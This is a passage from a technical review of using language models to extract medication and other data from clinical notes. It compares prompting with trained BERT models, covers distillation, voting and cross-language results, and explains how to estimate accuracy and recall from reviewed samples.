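Smaller models did best with sentences, and Mistral's F1 was 19 points higher with sentences than with JSON. The paper recommends sentences for models of up to 8 billion parameters and JSON for those of 70 billion or more. However, the sentence version had already sorted the active drugs from the old ones, which was most of the task, so the sorting may have helped more than the sentence format. For the largest model, the difference between JSON and sentences was not statistically significant.

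The paper attributes Llama 70B's poor timeline score to difficulty reasoning about time. That seems doubtful, because every line of the timeline stated whether the prescription was active. Most of the model's 73 timeline entries marked wrong were correct drugs with extra text, such as an RxNorm number, which the exact-match scoring rejected. BioMistral, which had extra training on medical papers, scored zeros because it produced garbled text or repeated the prompt and never returned a readable list.

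Omissions were more common than fabrications. Average precision was higher than recall in 15 of the 20 combinations and equal in the other five, including four in which BioMistral scored zero on both. With JSON, Mistral had a precision of 0.89 but a recall of 0.67, and it missed the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide in 34 of the 53 patients who were taking it.

Recall depended much more on the number of drugs to list than on the length of the record. Mistral's recall was 0.96 for patients with one active drug and 0.24 for those with 11, while Llama 70B found nearly all the drugs even for patients with 16. Recall did not fall as histories grew from 10 to more than 25 years. This supports the idea that small models miss drugs because they end the list too early, rather than because they can't find them.

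These records already contained a status for each drug, so ordinary code could have produced the lists. The scores are weak evidence of how well the models would read free text. But a hospital using a small model should check whether its export software keeps headings and tables, since losing them changes the layout in a similar way.

### Changing the model

Newer versions can be worse at a particular task. In the lung disease study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a recall of 0.796, compared with 0.913 for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it would miss about 117 more of every 1,000 cases where the correct answer is "yes". If a disease registry upgraded halfway through a study, these extra misses could look like a real change in its patients. Chen and colleagues suspect that newer models are worse at following the instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". However, they had tuned the prompts on GPT-4o,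 and those prompts may have suited the older Claude better.

Individual answers can change even when overall accuracy is similar. When Murin kept the prompt the same and replaced GPT-5.4 with nano, the answer for the main admission reason changed on 46% to 48% of notes. That was about four times as many as when he reworded GPT-5.4's prompt. He compared two model sizes released in the same month, so replacing a model with its direct successor may change fewer answers.

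Hospitals don't always know when a model has changed. Stanford's system sent requests to OpenAI models under general names such as "gpt-4o", and the replies did not include the exact version. Murin recommends using a fixed version, or hosting the model locally, and repeating the consistency tests after any change. Sugihara and colleagues also recommend keeping a log of prompts, model versions, settings and dates.

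### Voting and flagging disagreements

One way to reduce run-to-run variation is to ask several times and keep the most common answer. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026) describes a system that does this with three runs per note to extract patients' social circumstances, and reports that it improved F1. If each run is right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the majority of three runs is right with probability

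$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

If the model gets an entry right 90% of the time, voting raises this to 97%. But if it gets an entry right only 20% of the time, perhaps because it usually misreads an abbreviation, voting lowers this to 10%.

A system that extracts a table has to vote on each entry separately. Suppose three runs on the invented note gave these results:

| Entry | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Majority | Correct answer |
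|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| metformin, frequency | daily | BID | daily | daily | daily |
| PCN, status | missing | neither | missing | missing | neither |
| lisinopril, status | active | active | active | active | discontinued |

Voting corrects the metformin entry but discards the penicillin allergy, which one run had found. If the system instead flagged every disagreement, a human reviewer could correct both. Neither method would catch the lisinopril error, because it appears in all three runs.

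At temperature 0, repeated runs of one model are usually so similar that voting achieves little, whereas different models are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) found that voting over five runs of one model matched the reference on 89.2% of items, compared with 93.3% when the five runs came from different models. The texts were scientific papers, so the gain on clinical notes could be larger or smaller.

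A confidence label can also reflect how directly the source supports the answer. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), "high" confidence requires every run to give the same value and the source to state it explicitly. For medication tables, the second condition would prevent a "high" rating for a dose that every run had guessed from general medical knowledge.

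There is less evidence on how well disagreement identifies errors in information extracted from clinical notes. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) describes using two models to look for symptoms in the notes of patients with Rett syndrome, a rare neurological disorder. Seventeen of the symptoms had no reference standard, so the researchers proposed using disagreement between the models to decide which prompts to improve and which answers to review. They say their spot-check was too small to validate this idea, and it found low accuracy among some answers where both models had said "yes". Reviewers would therefore need to check a random sample of the agreed answers as well as the disputed ones.

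## What labelled data still adds

A hospital that is unhappy with its prompted model can pay experts to label some notes, then train a model on them. The usual choice is BERT, a family of small language models that Google introduced in 2018. These models learn from labelled examples to label each word of a text or the text as a whole, rather than to write answers. The experts' labels are worth their cost only if the model learns something from them that nobody could put in a prompt.

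### How many notes it takes to overtake a prompt

*Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* (Ojemann, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports how many labels one task needed. Annotators had marked 1,000 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania for whether each patient had been free of seizures since the last visit or for the past year, whichever was shorter. The team trained a clinical version of BERT on up to 700 of the notes and tested it on the other 300. They also ran Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model now of historical interest, on the same 300 notes without giving it any examples.

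Llama 2 was right on 74% of the notes, and BERT was right on 84% when trained on all 700 training notes. BERT did worse than Llama 2 with 140 training notes or fewer, and was not significantly better until it had 420. Labelling 420 notes would take about 187 hours at the speed Goel and colleagues measured for medication labels. A seizure note takes each annotator less time because it needs one answer instead of a full medication table, but each note also needed three annotators.

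The figure of 420 depends on the prompt. Three other zero-shot prompts scored between 50% and 62%, no better than always giving the most common answer. The successful one supplied the date of the note in a separate message, which probably helped because the task is about elapsed time. BERT would have needed fewer labels to overtake a worse prompt, and would probably need more to overtake a newer model.

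The zero-shot system also used some human labels. The team compared prompts using the 300 labelled test notes. Llama 2 also gave long answers, so they trained a second BERT model to sort these into "yes", "no" and "unclear", using 420 answers they had sorted by hand. Sorting answers is much quicker than reading notes, but a hospital would still have to do it. A current model with a fixed output schema would avoid this step.

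Labelling more than a few hundred notes may add little. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 600 labelled documents for classifying clinical texts. Extracting many fields can require more, because a rare field may appear in only a few of the 600.

### What the labels teach

Xi, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, compared GPT-4o with a BERT model trained on 729 labelled documents. The texts were reference articles about rare diseases, which are tidier than patient notes. The systems had to find four kinds of phrase, and these were the F1 scores:

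| Kind of phrase | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4o, best with examples | Trained BERT | GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.702 | 0.776 | 0.704 | 0.837 |
| Other disease | 0.314 | 0.518 | 0.491 | 0.702 |
| Sign | 0.392 | 0.478 | 0.538 | 0.541 |
| Symptom | 0.230 | 0.223 | 0.648 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o matched the trained model on the names of rare diseases but did much worse on symptoms. The difference probably comes from how the annotators used the term "symptom" rather than from GPT-4o lacking the general concept. They defined a symptom as something only the patient can report, such as pain, and a sign as something others can observe. One article says that affected children may have vomiting, lethargy and coma and may refuse to eat. The annotators marked only the lethargy and the refusal to eat as symptoms. A parent can see a child refuse food, so even a careful reader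 of the definitions could label the refusal a sign.

Adding the definitions and some rules to the prompt raised GPT-4o's precision on symptoms from 0.05 to 0.14, still far below the trained model's 0.67. The test documents contained only 53 symptoms, so these figures are rough. The rules came from errors on labelled documents, so the prompt was only loosely zero-shot.

A trained model's advantage can depend heavily on the annotators' habits. Agrawal and colleagues found that, on trial abstracts, a BERT model trained on 4,800 labelled examples beat zero-shot GPT-3 at marking the words that describe a treatment, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.61. But when two annotators listed the treatments actually compared in 20 of the abstracts, GPT-3 got the list right for 17 and the trained model for 7. The trained model had learned which words annotators tend to mark, which is what the first test measured.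 A researcher who wants to know what a trial compared would be better off with GPT-3.

The Japanese case reports used by Han and colleagues are an extreme example. The labelling scheme has 113 categories, which distinguish, for example, a finding in the patient from one in a relative, and a confirmed finding from a suspected one. Two BERT models trained on 1,672 labelled sentences reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.34 for the best zero-shot model. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned the large models on the same sentences, all eight with at least 13 billion parameters beat BERT, with scores of 0.88 to 0.91. The models can't have learned much Japanese or medicine from so few sentences, so they must mostly have learned the labelling scheme.

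A hospital can therefore expect labels to help most when its schema includes unusual distinctions. It should first try writing those distinctions into the prompt, as with the rule for drugs on hold. Labels are harder to replace when the annotators can't state the rule they follow. A hospital that has labels can also use them to fine-tune a large model, which gave the best results on the Japanese reports and on three of the four kinds of phrase in the rare-disease articles.

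### Moving to another hospital

Labels from one hospital may not suit the next. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, tested this with 1,588 notes from four sources, labelled under one set of rules. The systems had to find medical problems, tests, drugs and other treatments, then link each to details such as its dose, date or severity. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned both BERT and several Llama models on three of the sources and kept the i2b2 notes purely for testing. They did not test zero-shot prompts. The table gives F1 scores under exact matching:

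| Source | Training notes | Finding, Llama 3 70B | Finding, BERT | Linking, Llama 3 70B | Linking, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians, Texas | 1,292 | 0.932 | 0.921 | 0.937 | 0.898 |
| MTSamples, sample reports | 96 | 0.876 | 0.833 | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.858 | 0.808 |
| i2b2 | none | 0.872 | 0.798 | 0.744 | 0.703 |

With plenty of notes from the same source, Llama was barely better than BERT at finding phrases, but it was 7 points ahead on the unfamiliar i2b2 notes. Compared with the Texas notes, BERT lost 12 points at finding phrases and Llama lost 6. Both lost about 19 points at linking, so Llama's larger size did not reduce that loss. For a medication table, the loss in linking is more worrying than the loss in finding phrases.

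A model trained on one hospital's labelled notes is likely to lose more accuracy at a new hospital than a model that is only prompted, because it has been fitted to the first hospital's notes. Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026), in *Bridging the Domain Divide*, had models assign each line of a note to a section, such as "allergies" or "family history". On MIMIC-III notes, the best models trained on labelled MIMIC-III notes had a macro F1 of 0.69, while Llama 3.3 70B, prompted without training, had 0.48. On 100 obstetrics notes from Chicago, Llama did better, with 0.67 compared with 0.50 for the best trained model.

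Some of this reversal comes from the set-up. The task was easier for the prompted model, Llama, on the obstetrics notes because they had only 28 possible sections, compared with 51 in the MIMIC-III notes. Its prompt also included a short example of the output format, and GPT-4o replaced any section names that Llama made up. Still, Llama scored 0.58 on the obstetrics notes without those corrections. The trained models also had an advantage, because they were not tested on obstetric sections they had never seen.

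The seizure study shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. On notes by neurologists who did not specialise in epilepsy, the trained BERT's accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, while Llama 2 stayed at 76%. Llama 2 had not been trained on one hospital's notes, but this did not help much when the notes were vague, and both models were right only about half the time on notes by doctors outside neurology.

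### Speed and cost

BERT's main remaining advantage is speed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, BERT took about 1.9 seconds to process a MIMIC-III note, compared with 16 seconds for Llama 3 8B and 81 for Llama 3 70B. At those rates, the discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV-Note would take BERT about a week, the 8B model two months and the 70B model ten months. The 70B model also needed two graphics cards instead of one. More hardware and newer software would shorten these times, but the gap would still matter to a hospital that reprocesses its whole archive whenever the schema changes.

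The 8B Llama model took 39 hours to train and BERT took 97, because BERT went through the notes 20 times and Llama only twice. The 8B model scored 0.852 at finding phrases in the i2b2 notes, much closer to the 70B model's score than to BERT's. For a hospital with labelled data and one good graphics card, a fine-tuned model of that size looks like the best compromise.

### Specialised reports

Specialised reports use unfamiliar vocabulary, and few of them are labelled. *Exploring the limits of LLMs in low-resource information extraction* describes 100 brain MRI reports from epilepsy care, labelled with 152 kinds of entity. A small open-weight model beat ready-made medical software, both with a few examples in its prompt and after fine-tuning, but its scores remained modest.

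That result is weak evidence of whether general models can interpret epilepsy scan reports. The dataset had more kinds of entity than reports, so many kinds must have had very few training examples, and the annotators often disagreed. A low score therefore partly reflects the quality of the labels, as it did for reasons and durations in medication notes. The obstetrics result suggests that a specialty's text is not a serious obstacle in itself when the categories are clear.

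### Languages other than English

A poor result on Italian or Punjabi notes could be due to the language, a hard task or a weak model. Few studies hold two of these constant while changing the third.

*Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) used Llama 3.1 to extract 26 variables from Dutch reports and from English translations of the same reports. When Llama did the translating, accuracy stayed about the same on most variables but fell from 66% to 37% on one. Dutch radiologists at the hospital use "splinterinfarcten" for small, streak-like areas of damage in the cerebellum, and Llama often translated this as "small infarct", which loses the shape. When a separate program did the translating, the original Dutch gave better results on 13 of the 26 variables. This suggests that Dutch was not a serious handicap, and that hospitals should probably leave their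 notes in the original language.

Bannour, Assié and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction*, used the same model, Qwen2.5 72B, on French and English text. The task was to find the date of a given event in a note, such as a diagnosis. With no examples, the model's best F1 on reports from a Paris hospital was 0.68 for rare-disease diagnoses and 0.61 for signs and symptoms. On the English i2b2 notes, its best F1 was 0.40.

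French is surely not easier for the model than English, but differences between tasks can easily outweigh the effect of language. The i2b2 annotators marked far more events per note, often with dates the text only implies, and agreed with one another less. The team also refined its prompts on French reports before translating them.

In French, the prompts also did better than trained models, which scored 0.58 and 0.42. Those models were trained on only 147 labelled links between events and dates, so the result fits the seizure study, in which BERT did worse than the prompt when trained on few labels. The best prompts included a manually checked list of the dates in each report. Given only the report text, Qwen2.5 still did better than the trained models, scoring 0.64 and 0.58.

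*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) tested models on sorting orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories without examples. The best F1 was 0.22 in English, 0.33 in Hindi and 0.17 in Punjabi, all far below trained models. Random guessing among six equally common categories would score about 0.17. The models also scored poorly in English, so language can't be the main explanation, although it may have lowered the Punjabi score.

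Results in German are more encouraging. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026) tested how well 17 models could score the Charlson index from the diagnosis lists of 200 patients at a Zurich hospital. The index adds up points for a patient's diseases to predict the risk of death, so one missed disease can make the total wrong. The best model, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, matched the experts' agreed score for 78.5% of patients. Pairs of the three experts agreed with each other for 84% to 89% of patients.

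The model was right for 98% of the healthiest patients and 56% of the sickest. The drop most likely comes from the number and vagueness of the diagnoses. It can't come from the language, since all the lists were in German. When the experts reviewed the model's 43 mismatches, they judged the model correct in about a quarter. In nearly a quarter more, the list was too incomplete to decide, for example because it included kidney failure but not its severity.

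The Italian results look much worse, but it is hard to attribute this to the language. Kembu, Morandini and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Truly Multilingual?*, tested six older open-weight models, most of them with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on 8,223 patient histories. They kept the prompt plain to imitate a doctor with no technical training. For five diseases, including diabetes, one model answered "yes" for nearly every patient and two others almost never did. Kembu and colleagues conclude that such models can't replace hand-written text patterns.

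There were no English notes for comparison, and weak models often fail in this way in any language. The tests also favoured the patterns. The main test used the patterns' own output as the reference standard. In the other, doctors checked 100 records in which the patterns had found no disease. The patterns were right in 92% of them, but a program that always answered "no" would have got the same score.

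For Spanish, the second-hand evidence conflicts. Han and colleagues cite a 2024 study of several languages in which prompted models performed worse than trained ones. Xi and colleagues cite a study of English, French and Spanish in which prompts with well-chosen examples performed better.

For large models and widely used European languages, the language seems to matter less than the task. Llama 3.1 70B's high accuracy on Finnish records also supports this. I am much less confident about Punjabi or other languages with little medical text online, because the only results here come from weak models on a task they also failed in English.

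### Letting a large model do the labelling

A hospital with no labelled data can have a large model label its notes, then train a small model on the labelled notes. Researchers call this distillation. The small model can then process the whole archive at BERT's speed. *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives*, the protocol for a future study, describes a plan to do this for an entire patient cohort.

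Researchers can also use this method on text that a data agreement forbids them to send to a large language model. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-3 expand the abbreviations in the public CASI snippets, then trained a medical version of BERT on its answers. On CASI, the BERT model had an accuracy of 0.90 and a macro F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.86 and 0.69 for GPT-3. They then ran the BERT model on MIMIC text, which they weren't allowed to send to GPT-3, and it reached an accuracy of 0.78. An older model trained on millions of MIMIC notes had scored 0.74 on the same text.

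A student model can make fewer mistakes than the teacher model that labelled its training data. Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 sentences in which "d/c'd" follows a drug's name, and wrongly marks a scattered 100 of the drugs as active. Nothing in the text distinguishes those 100 from the rest, so the student learns to answer "discontinued" nearly every time. But if the teacher marks every "held" drug as active, contrary to the schema, the labels are consistent and the student learns the mistake, which more notes labelled by the same teacher would only reinforce.

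In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained 1,260 small models to recognise when a radiology report rules out a finding, as in "no evidence of dissection". Each model was trained on between 42 and 4,200 reports from a Taiwanese hospital group, labelled either by experts or by a large model. The models trained on experts' labels always did better, by about 0.042 in F1 with few reports and 0.022 with many.

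The students may have averaged out the teachers' scattered errors and kept the systematic ones, which would explain the remaining gap. The results for different teachers also fit this explanation. GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974 on the task itself, with ten examples in its prompt, compared with 0.957 for Gemma 4 and 0.950 for Qwen3.6-Plus, yet all three produced about equally good students. Perhaps the weaker teachers' extra errors were mostly scattered, while all three got the same unusual rules wrong. Under one such rule, the annotators recorded no finding when a radiologist saw no stroke on a CT scan but suggested an MRI to rule out a very recent one.

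Unlike GPT-3's student, these students probably did no better than the best teacher. The best models trained on experts' labels scored 0.982 to 0.985, and the students scored 0.022 lower, at about 0.96. The reason to use the students is their speed. Labelling with GPT-5.3 Chat cost about $0.018 per report, or $76 for all 4,200, which Weng and colleagues estimate is cheaper than an expert who earns more than $1.50 an hour. The method still needs some expert work, because a radiologist had refined the prompt on about 80 reports and the teachers' ten examples had labels too.

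Other results are similar. *Efficient information extraction using LLMs and knowledge distillation*, a study of public messages about HPV, reports a score of 0.74 for a small student and 0.77 for its teacher, Llama 3.1 70B. On general text, *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that students improved quickly up to about 2,000 model-labelled sentences and hardly at all after 2,500. A hospital therefore doesn't need to have a model label its whole archive.

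A small model trained on a large model's labels should not be judged by how well it reproduces them. The pain protocol proposes choosing the small model's settings this way. A model that copied every label, including the wrong ones, would get a perfect score, so it would lose points for correcting a mistake.

### Making the text to fit the labels

Another way to get labels without annotators is to start with text that already contains the answer. For the MIMIC test of abbreviations, software searched the notes for full phrases such as "physical therapy", replaced them with "PT" and kept the original phrase as the label. This yields thousands of examples whose labels are correct because they come from the original notes.

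Doctors may not spell out the same meanings that they abbreviate. Always guessing an abbreviation's most common meaning was right 79% of the time on CASI but only 51% of the time on the altered MIMIC notes. Part of this gap may exist because doctors abbreviate the most common meaning and write the others in full, though the hospitals also differ. A model trained on the altered notes could then predict rare meanings too often.

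A language model can also write whole synthetic notes from a finished table. A hospital could supply the row "lisinopril, discontinued" and ask for a clinic note that contains it. Developers can generate as many examples of a rare status as they want, and using invented tables avoids most of the privacy problem.

The labels are right only if the model puts every fact into the note, and models often dropped facts when they rephrased long notes. If a synthetic note leaves out lisinopril but the table still lists it, the student learns to report a drug that the text does not mention. Software can catch many of these cases by searching the note for each drug's name. Checking whether the notes are messy enough is harder. A model is more likely to write "lisinopril was discontinued because of a cough" than "Lisinopril d/c'd 2/2 cough", and a student trained on the full sentence may fail on the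 shorthand in real notes.

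## Measuring accuracy without a labelled dataset

A hospital can prompt a model to fill in a medication table without labelled data, but it needs some labels to measure how often the table is wrong. Published scores are a poor substitute because accuracy varies widely between hospitals, fields and prompts, so someone has to check a sample of the hospital's own notes. A couple of hundred notes are enough to estimate how many of the entries are right, but can be far too few to estimate how many are missing.

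### How many notes to check

The usual formula for the number of cases needed to estimate a proportion is

$$n=\frac{z^2\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2},$$

where $p$ is the expected accuracy, $d$ is the acceptable margin of error and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The doctors who checked *MIMIC-Note-Extract* reviewed 171 cases per section because the team had assumed an accuracy of 80% and wanted a margin of 6 percentage points:

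$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.80\times 0.20}{0.06^2}\approx 170.7.$$

Halving the margin to 3 points quadruples the sample to 683 notes. A hospital that doesn't know what accuracy to expect can assume 50%, the worst case, which requires 267 notes for a 6-point margin. The size of the archive hardly matters as long as the sample is random and nobody used the sampled notes to write the prompt.

At the speed Goel and colleagues measured for labelling and correcting by hand, 171 summaries take about 76 hours and 683 take about 300.

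The formula treats each note as a single right or wrong answer. A medication table has many entries, but errors cluster within a note, so its entries aren't independent. For discharge medications, *MIMIC-Note-Extract* reports a margin of 1.17 points. The margin would have been about 0.8 if all 1,730 judgements had been independent.

A sample large enough to measure accuracy on drug names may be too small for other fields. The 216 summaries in Goel and colleagues' test set contain 7,603 drug names but only 467 durations. A status such as "on hold" could be so rare that 171 notes contain too few examples to measure accuracy on it.

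### Stopped drugs in Estonia

Šuvalov and colleagues studied why Estonian patients stop taking diabetes drugs and statins. They had records for a tenth of the population from 2012 to 2019. They used prescription data to find patients who had gone at least a year without buying a drug they used to take, which narrowed 1.2 million documents to 51,330 case histories.

Llama 3.1 70B, running locally, searched these notes for the drug's name, a phrase about stopping it and the reason. The few-shot prompt included ten examples chosen by a clinician. Because purchases of the drug had already ended, the team accepted "caused diarrhea" as a reason even if the note didn't mention stopping.

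To estimate precision, a medical expert reviewed 100 of the extracted cases for each drug group. To estimate recall, an expert read 100 histories per group in which the model had found no reason. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| | Diabetes drugs | Statins |
|---|---|---|
| Case histories searched | 24,040 | 27,290 |
| Histories with a reason and the right drug | 625 | 233 |
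| Precision, phrase about stopping | 0.93 (0.86–0.97) | 0.98 (0.93–0.99) |
| Precision, reason | 0.95 (0.89–0.98) | 0.96 (0.90–0.98) |
| Missed reasons in 100 negative histories | 1 | 2 |
| Estimated recall, reason for stopping any drug | 0.91 (0.65–1.00) | 0.82 (0.57–0.97) |

The recall intervals are much wider because each miss in the sample represents hundreds in the archive. The published figures imply that the model found a reason for stopping some drug in about 2,200 of the diabetes histories and none in the other 21,800. One miss in a sample of 100 from that second group scales up to 218 misses, which gives a recall of 2,200/(2,200 + 218), or 0.91. But one miss in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of 5.4%, in which case the model would have missed almost 1,200 reasons and its recall would be 0.65.

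These estimates cover reasons for stopping any drug. When the expert counted only reasons for stopping the drug under study, neither sample contained a miss. However, zero misses in 100 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, the model would have missed roughly 790 diabetes cases and 900 statin cases. Recall could therefore be as low as 0.44 for diabetes drugs and 0.20 for statins, so Šuvalov and colleagues were right not to estimate it.

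The uncertainty also affects the medical findings. Side effects accounted for 70% of the statin cases and 45% of the diabetes cases that the model found. If the model tended to miss cases with other reasons, such as cost, the true shares would be lower.

### Why misses are hard to count

Suppose 100 of 10,000 notes explain why a patient stopped a statin. A system finds 80 of them with no false positives, so its true recall is 0.80. The other 20 are among the 9,920 notes it marked negative, or about one in 500.

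A reviewer who reads 100 negative notes will find no misses about 82% of the time, which gives an estimated recall of 1.00. If the reviewer finds one, that miss scales up to an estimated 99, and the recall estimate falls to 0.45. No possible result of this review gives an estimate close to the true recall. The reviewer would have to read about 5,000 negative notes to expect to find even ten misses.

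A better approach is to search the negative notes for signs of a miss. Suppose 500 of them mention both a statin and a word such as "stopped", and these contain 18 of the 20 misses. A reviewer who reads 100 of the 500, chosen at random, can expect to find three or four. The reviewer still needs a random sample of the remaining notes, because a keyword search can't find misspelt drug names or unusual phrases. To estimate the total number of misses, the reviewer multiplies each group's miss rate by the number of notes in that group and adds the two results.

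A study in Estonia similarly used prescription data to remove most of the irrelevant notes before the model processed any. The estimated recall applies only to the notes that remained, so it doesn't cover, for example, a patient who stopped a statin because of muscle pain and bought it again six months later.

Some hospitals already have labels made for another purpose. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, reused a chart review of 10,659 patients from Calgary to test how well open-weight models identify other illnesses. The small Llama 3.2 3B had an average recall of 0.97 but a precision of only 0.4. A full set of labels gives both figures, whereas reviewing only the notes the model marked negative would have missed its many false positives and made it look excellent.

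### Blind labels and corrected drafts

An expert who checks a model's output may accept a plausible entry that they wouldn't have written themselves, or fail to look for entries the model missed. In blind annotation, experts instead label the notes without seeing the output. For *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening*, two clinicians independently reviewed the records of 99 patients to decide who qualified for lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug. They then met to settle their disagreements, and the researchers compared the model's answers with the agreed ones.

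Adding a second reviewer doesn't remove the bias if both see the same output. High agreement between them can also be misleading when most entries are correct. Suppose two reviewers each mark 3% of a model's entries as wrong and give the same verdict on 95% of entries. Cohen's kappa is only 0.14, because they would agree on 94% by chance. The *MIMIC-Note-Extract* team used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently:

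$$AC_1=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=2q(1-q),$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $q$ is the average share of entries marked correct. With $q$ at 0.97, AC1 is 0.95. Yet in this example the reviewers agree on only one in eleven of the entries that either of them marked as wrong. A hospital should therefore look at how far the two lists of errors overlap as well as at the agreement score.

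Correcting a model's draft is quicker than labelling from scratch, and Goel and colleagues measured what this does to the labels. Google's PaLM 2 drafted medication labels for the 216 i2b2 summaries, and experts corrected them. The table compares the results with the original i2b2 labels, without requiring each field to be linked to its drug:

| Labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
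| Human first pass | 0.893 | 0.789 | 0.838 |
| Model draft | 0.762 | 0.850 | 0.804 |
| Human first pass, corrected by an expert | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.910 |
| Model draft, corrected by an expert | 0.893 | 0.921 | 0.907 |

The team deliberately tuned the drafts to include too much, because experts can delete a wrong label faster than they can add a missing one. They chose prompts by the F2 score, which gives recall more weight:

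$$F_2=\frac{5}{4/\text{recall}+1/\text{precision}}.$$

By this measure the model's draft beats the human first pass, 0.83 to 0.81, although its F1 is lower.

The corrected labels were almost equally good whether or not the draft came from the model. Precision was 1.4 points lower with the model's draft, perhaps because the experts didn't remove some of its extra entries. Any bias from seeing the draft was therefore probably small in this study.

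The time saved depends on the comparison. One person correcting the model's draft took 58% less time than two people working in turn. But experts who labelled from scratch, with nobody correcting them, took 16.2 minutes per document and reached an F1 of 0.900. Correcting the model's draft of the same documents took 12.0 minutes and gave an F1 of 0.899. A hospital that already has good annotators would therefore save closer to a quarter of their time.

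A reference standard made by correcting a model's drafts can overestimate that model's recall. Suppose a note collection contains 1,000 true entries. The model finds 850 and an expert adds 71 more, which matches the recall figures in the table. If the expert's version becomes the reference, the model's recall appears to be 92% (850 of 921) instead of 85%. Having experts label even part of the test sample without seeing the model's drafts would show how large this effect is.

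### Faults in the reference standard

Blind labels can be wrong too. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, and a system that copies the annotators' mistakes scores higher.

Sometimes the labels follow rules the model was never given. Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, tested five models on CLIP, a set of discharge summaries in which experts marked the actions needed after the patient went home. On actions involving medication, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.67 for a BERT model trained on CLIP's labels.

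CLIP's rules automatically label every sentence under "Discharge instructions" as an instruction to the patient. In that section, the sentence "STOPPED: Lasix, please stop taking this medication" often gets only that label. A model that also marks it as a medication change then scores lower, even though its answer is sensible. BERT can learn the convention from the training labels.

Other labels follow no clear rule. In one list of discharge drugs, the annotators marked two antibiotics as needing follow-up but not aspirin or enalapril. A rule that only short courses count might explain this, but it would not explain why they also marked a sentence about doctors stopping ampicillin during the hospital stay, which left nothing to follow up.

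Dalmia and colleagues didn't count how many errors came from the labels, so the corrected scores could still favour BERT. The models clearly made some mistakes themselves. For example, they often missed a sentence about starting warfarin that is in the past tense but implies the patient will need more blood tests.

The paper's comparison of GPT-5.2 with BERT shows why the choice of score matters. It concludes that GPT-5.2 was better at deciding whether a sentence calls for any action, scoring 0.895 to BERT's 0.668. But the BERT figure appears to be its average over the seven types of action, which is a harder task. BERT had the higher F1 for sentences that call for action, at 0.866 against 0.813 for GPT-5.2.

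Experts can also disagree about what a note means. In the Estonian study, GPT-4o sorted the extracted reasons into categories such as side effects and lack of benefit. For statins, the kappa between GPT-4o and each of the two experts was 0.59 and 0.85, and the kappa between the experts was 0.64. The model's measured performance therefore depended heavily on which expert was used as the reference.

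Identifying who had stopped the drug was harder. Llama was right for 80% of the diabetes cases and 67% of the statin cases. Estonian doctors often write phrases such as "statiinid - lõpetatud" ("statins - stopped"), which don't identify whose decision it was, and these accounted for a disproportionate share of the errors.

Relying on one annotator is especially risky. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites error rates of 15% to over 40% when a single person extracts data for systematic reviews. Its team used two reviewers and still had to correct about a third of the data-sharing labels it audited. The reviewers had mostly disagreed about definitions rather than overlooked text. They were labelling journal articles, but annotators of clinical notes should probably also agree on their rules before labelling the test sample.

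Even good annotators may record only one of several valid answers. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* examined 100 questions about patient records and found that 87 had at least one other reasonable interpretation. Scoring each response against the reference answer that suited it best raised the average recall of facts by 0.12. This measure is optimistic because extra references can only raise a score, but a single reference was clearly too strict. For a medication table, annotators could list acceptable alternatives, such as "3 weeks" and "for 3 weeks".

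A reference standard also loses value if it was in a model's training data, as may be the case for the labels that Agrawal and colleagues published for CASI. The benchmark's team addressed this by generating a new test from 2026 admissions. Qwen 3.5 27B had an average recall of 0.70 on the new test and 0.73 on the old one, which gives little reason to suspect that it had memorised answers. A hospital can protect against this problem most simply by testing models on its own unpublished notes.

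Synthetic notes can serve as test cases before any real notes have been labelled. Saha and Edgcomb developed their prompts on notes written by GPT-4o and ran the final test on notes written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using a different model for the test notes guards against fitting a prompt to one model's writing style, but notes from either model may not resemble those doctors write in a hurry.

### Models as judges

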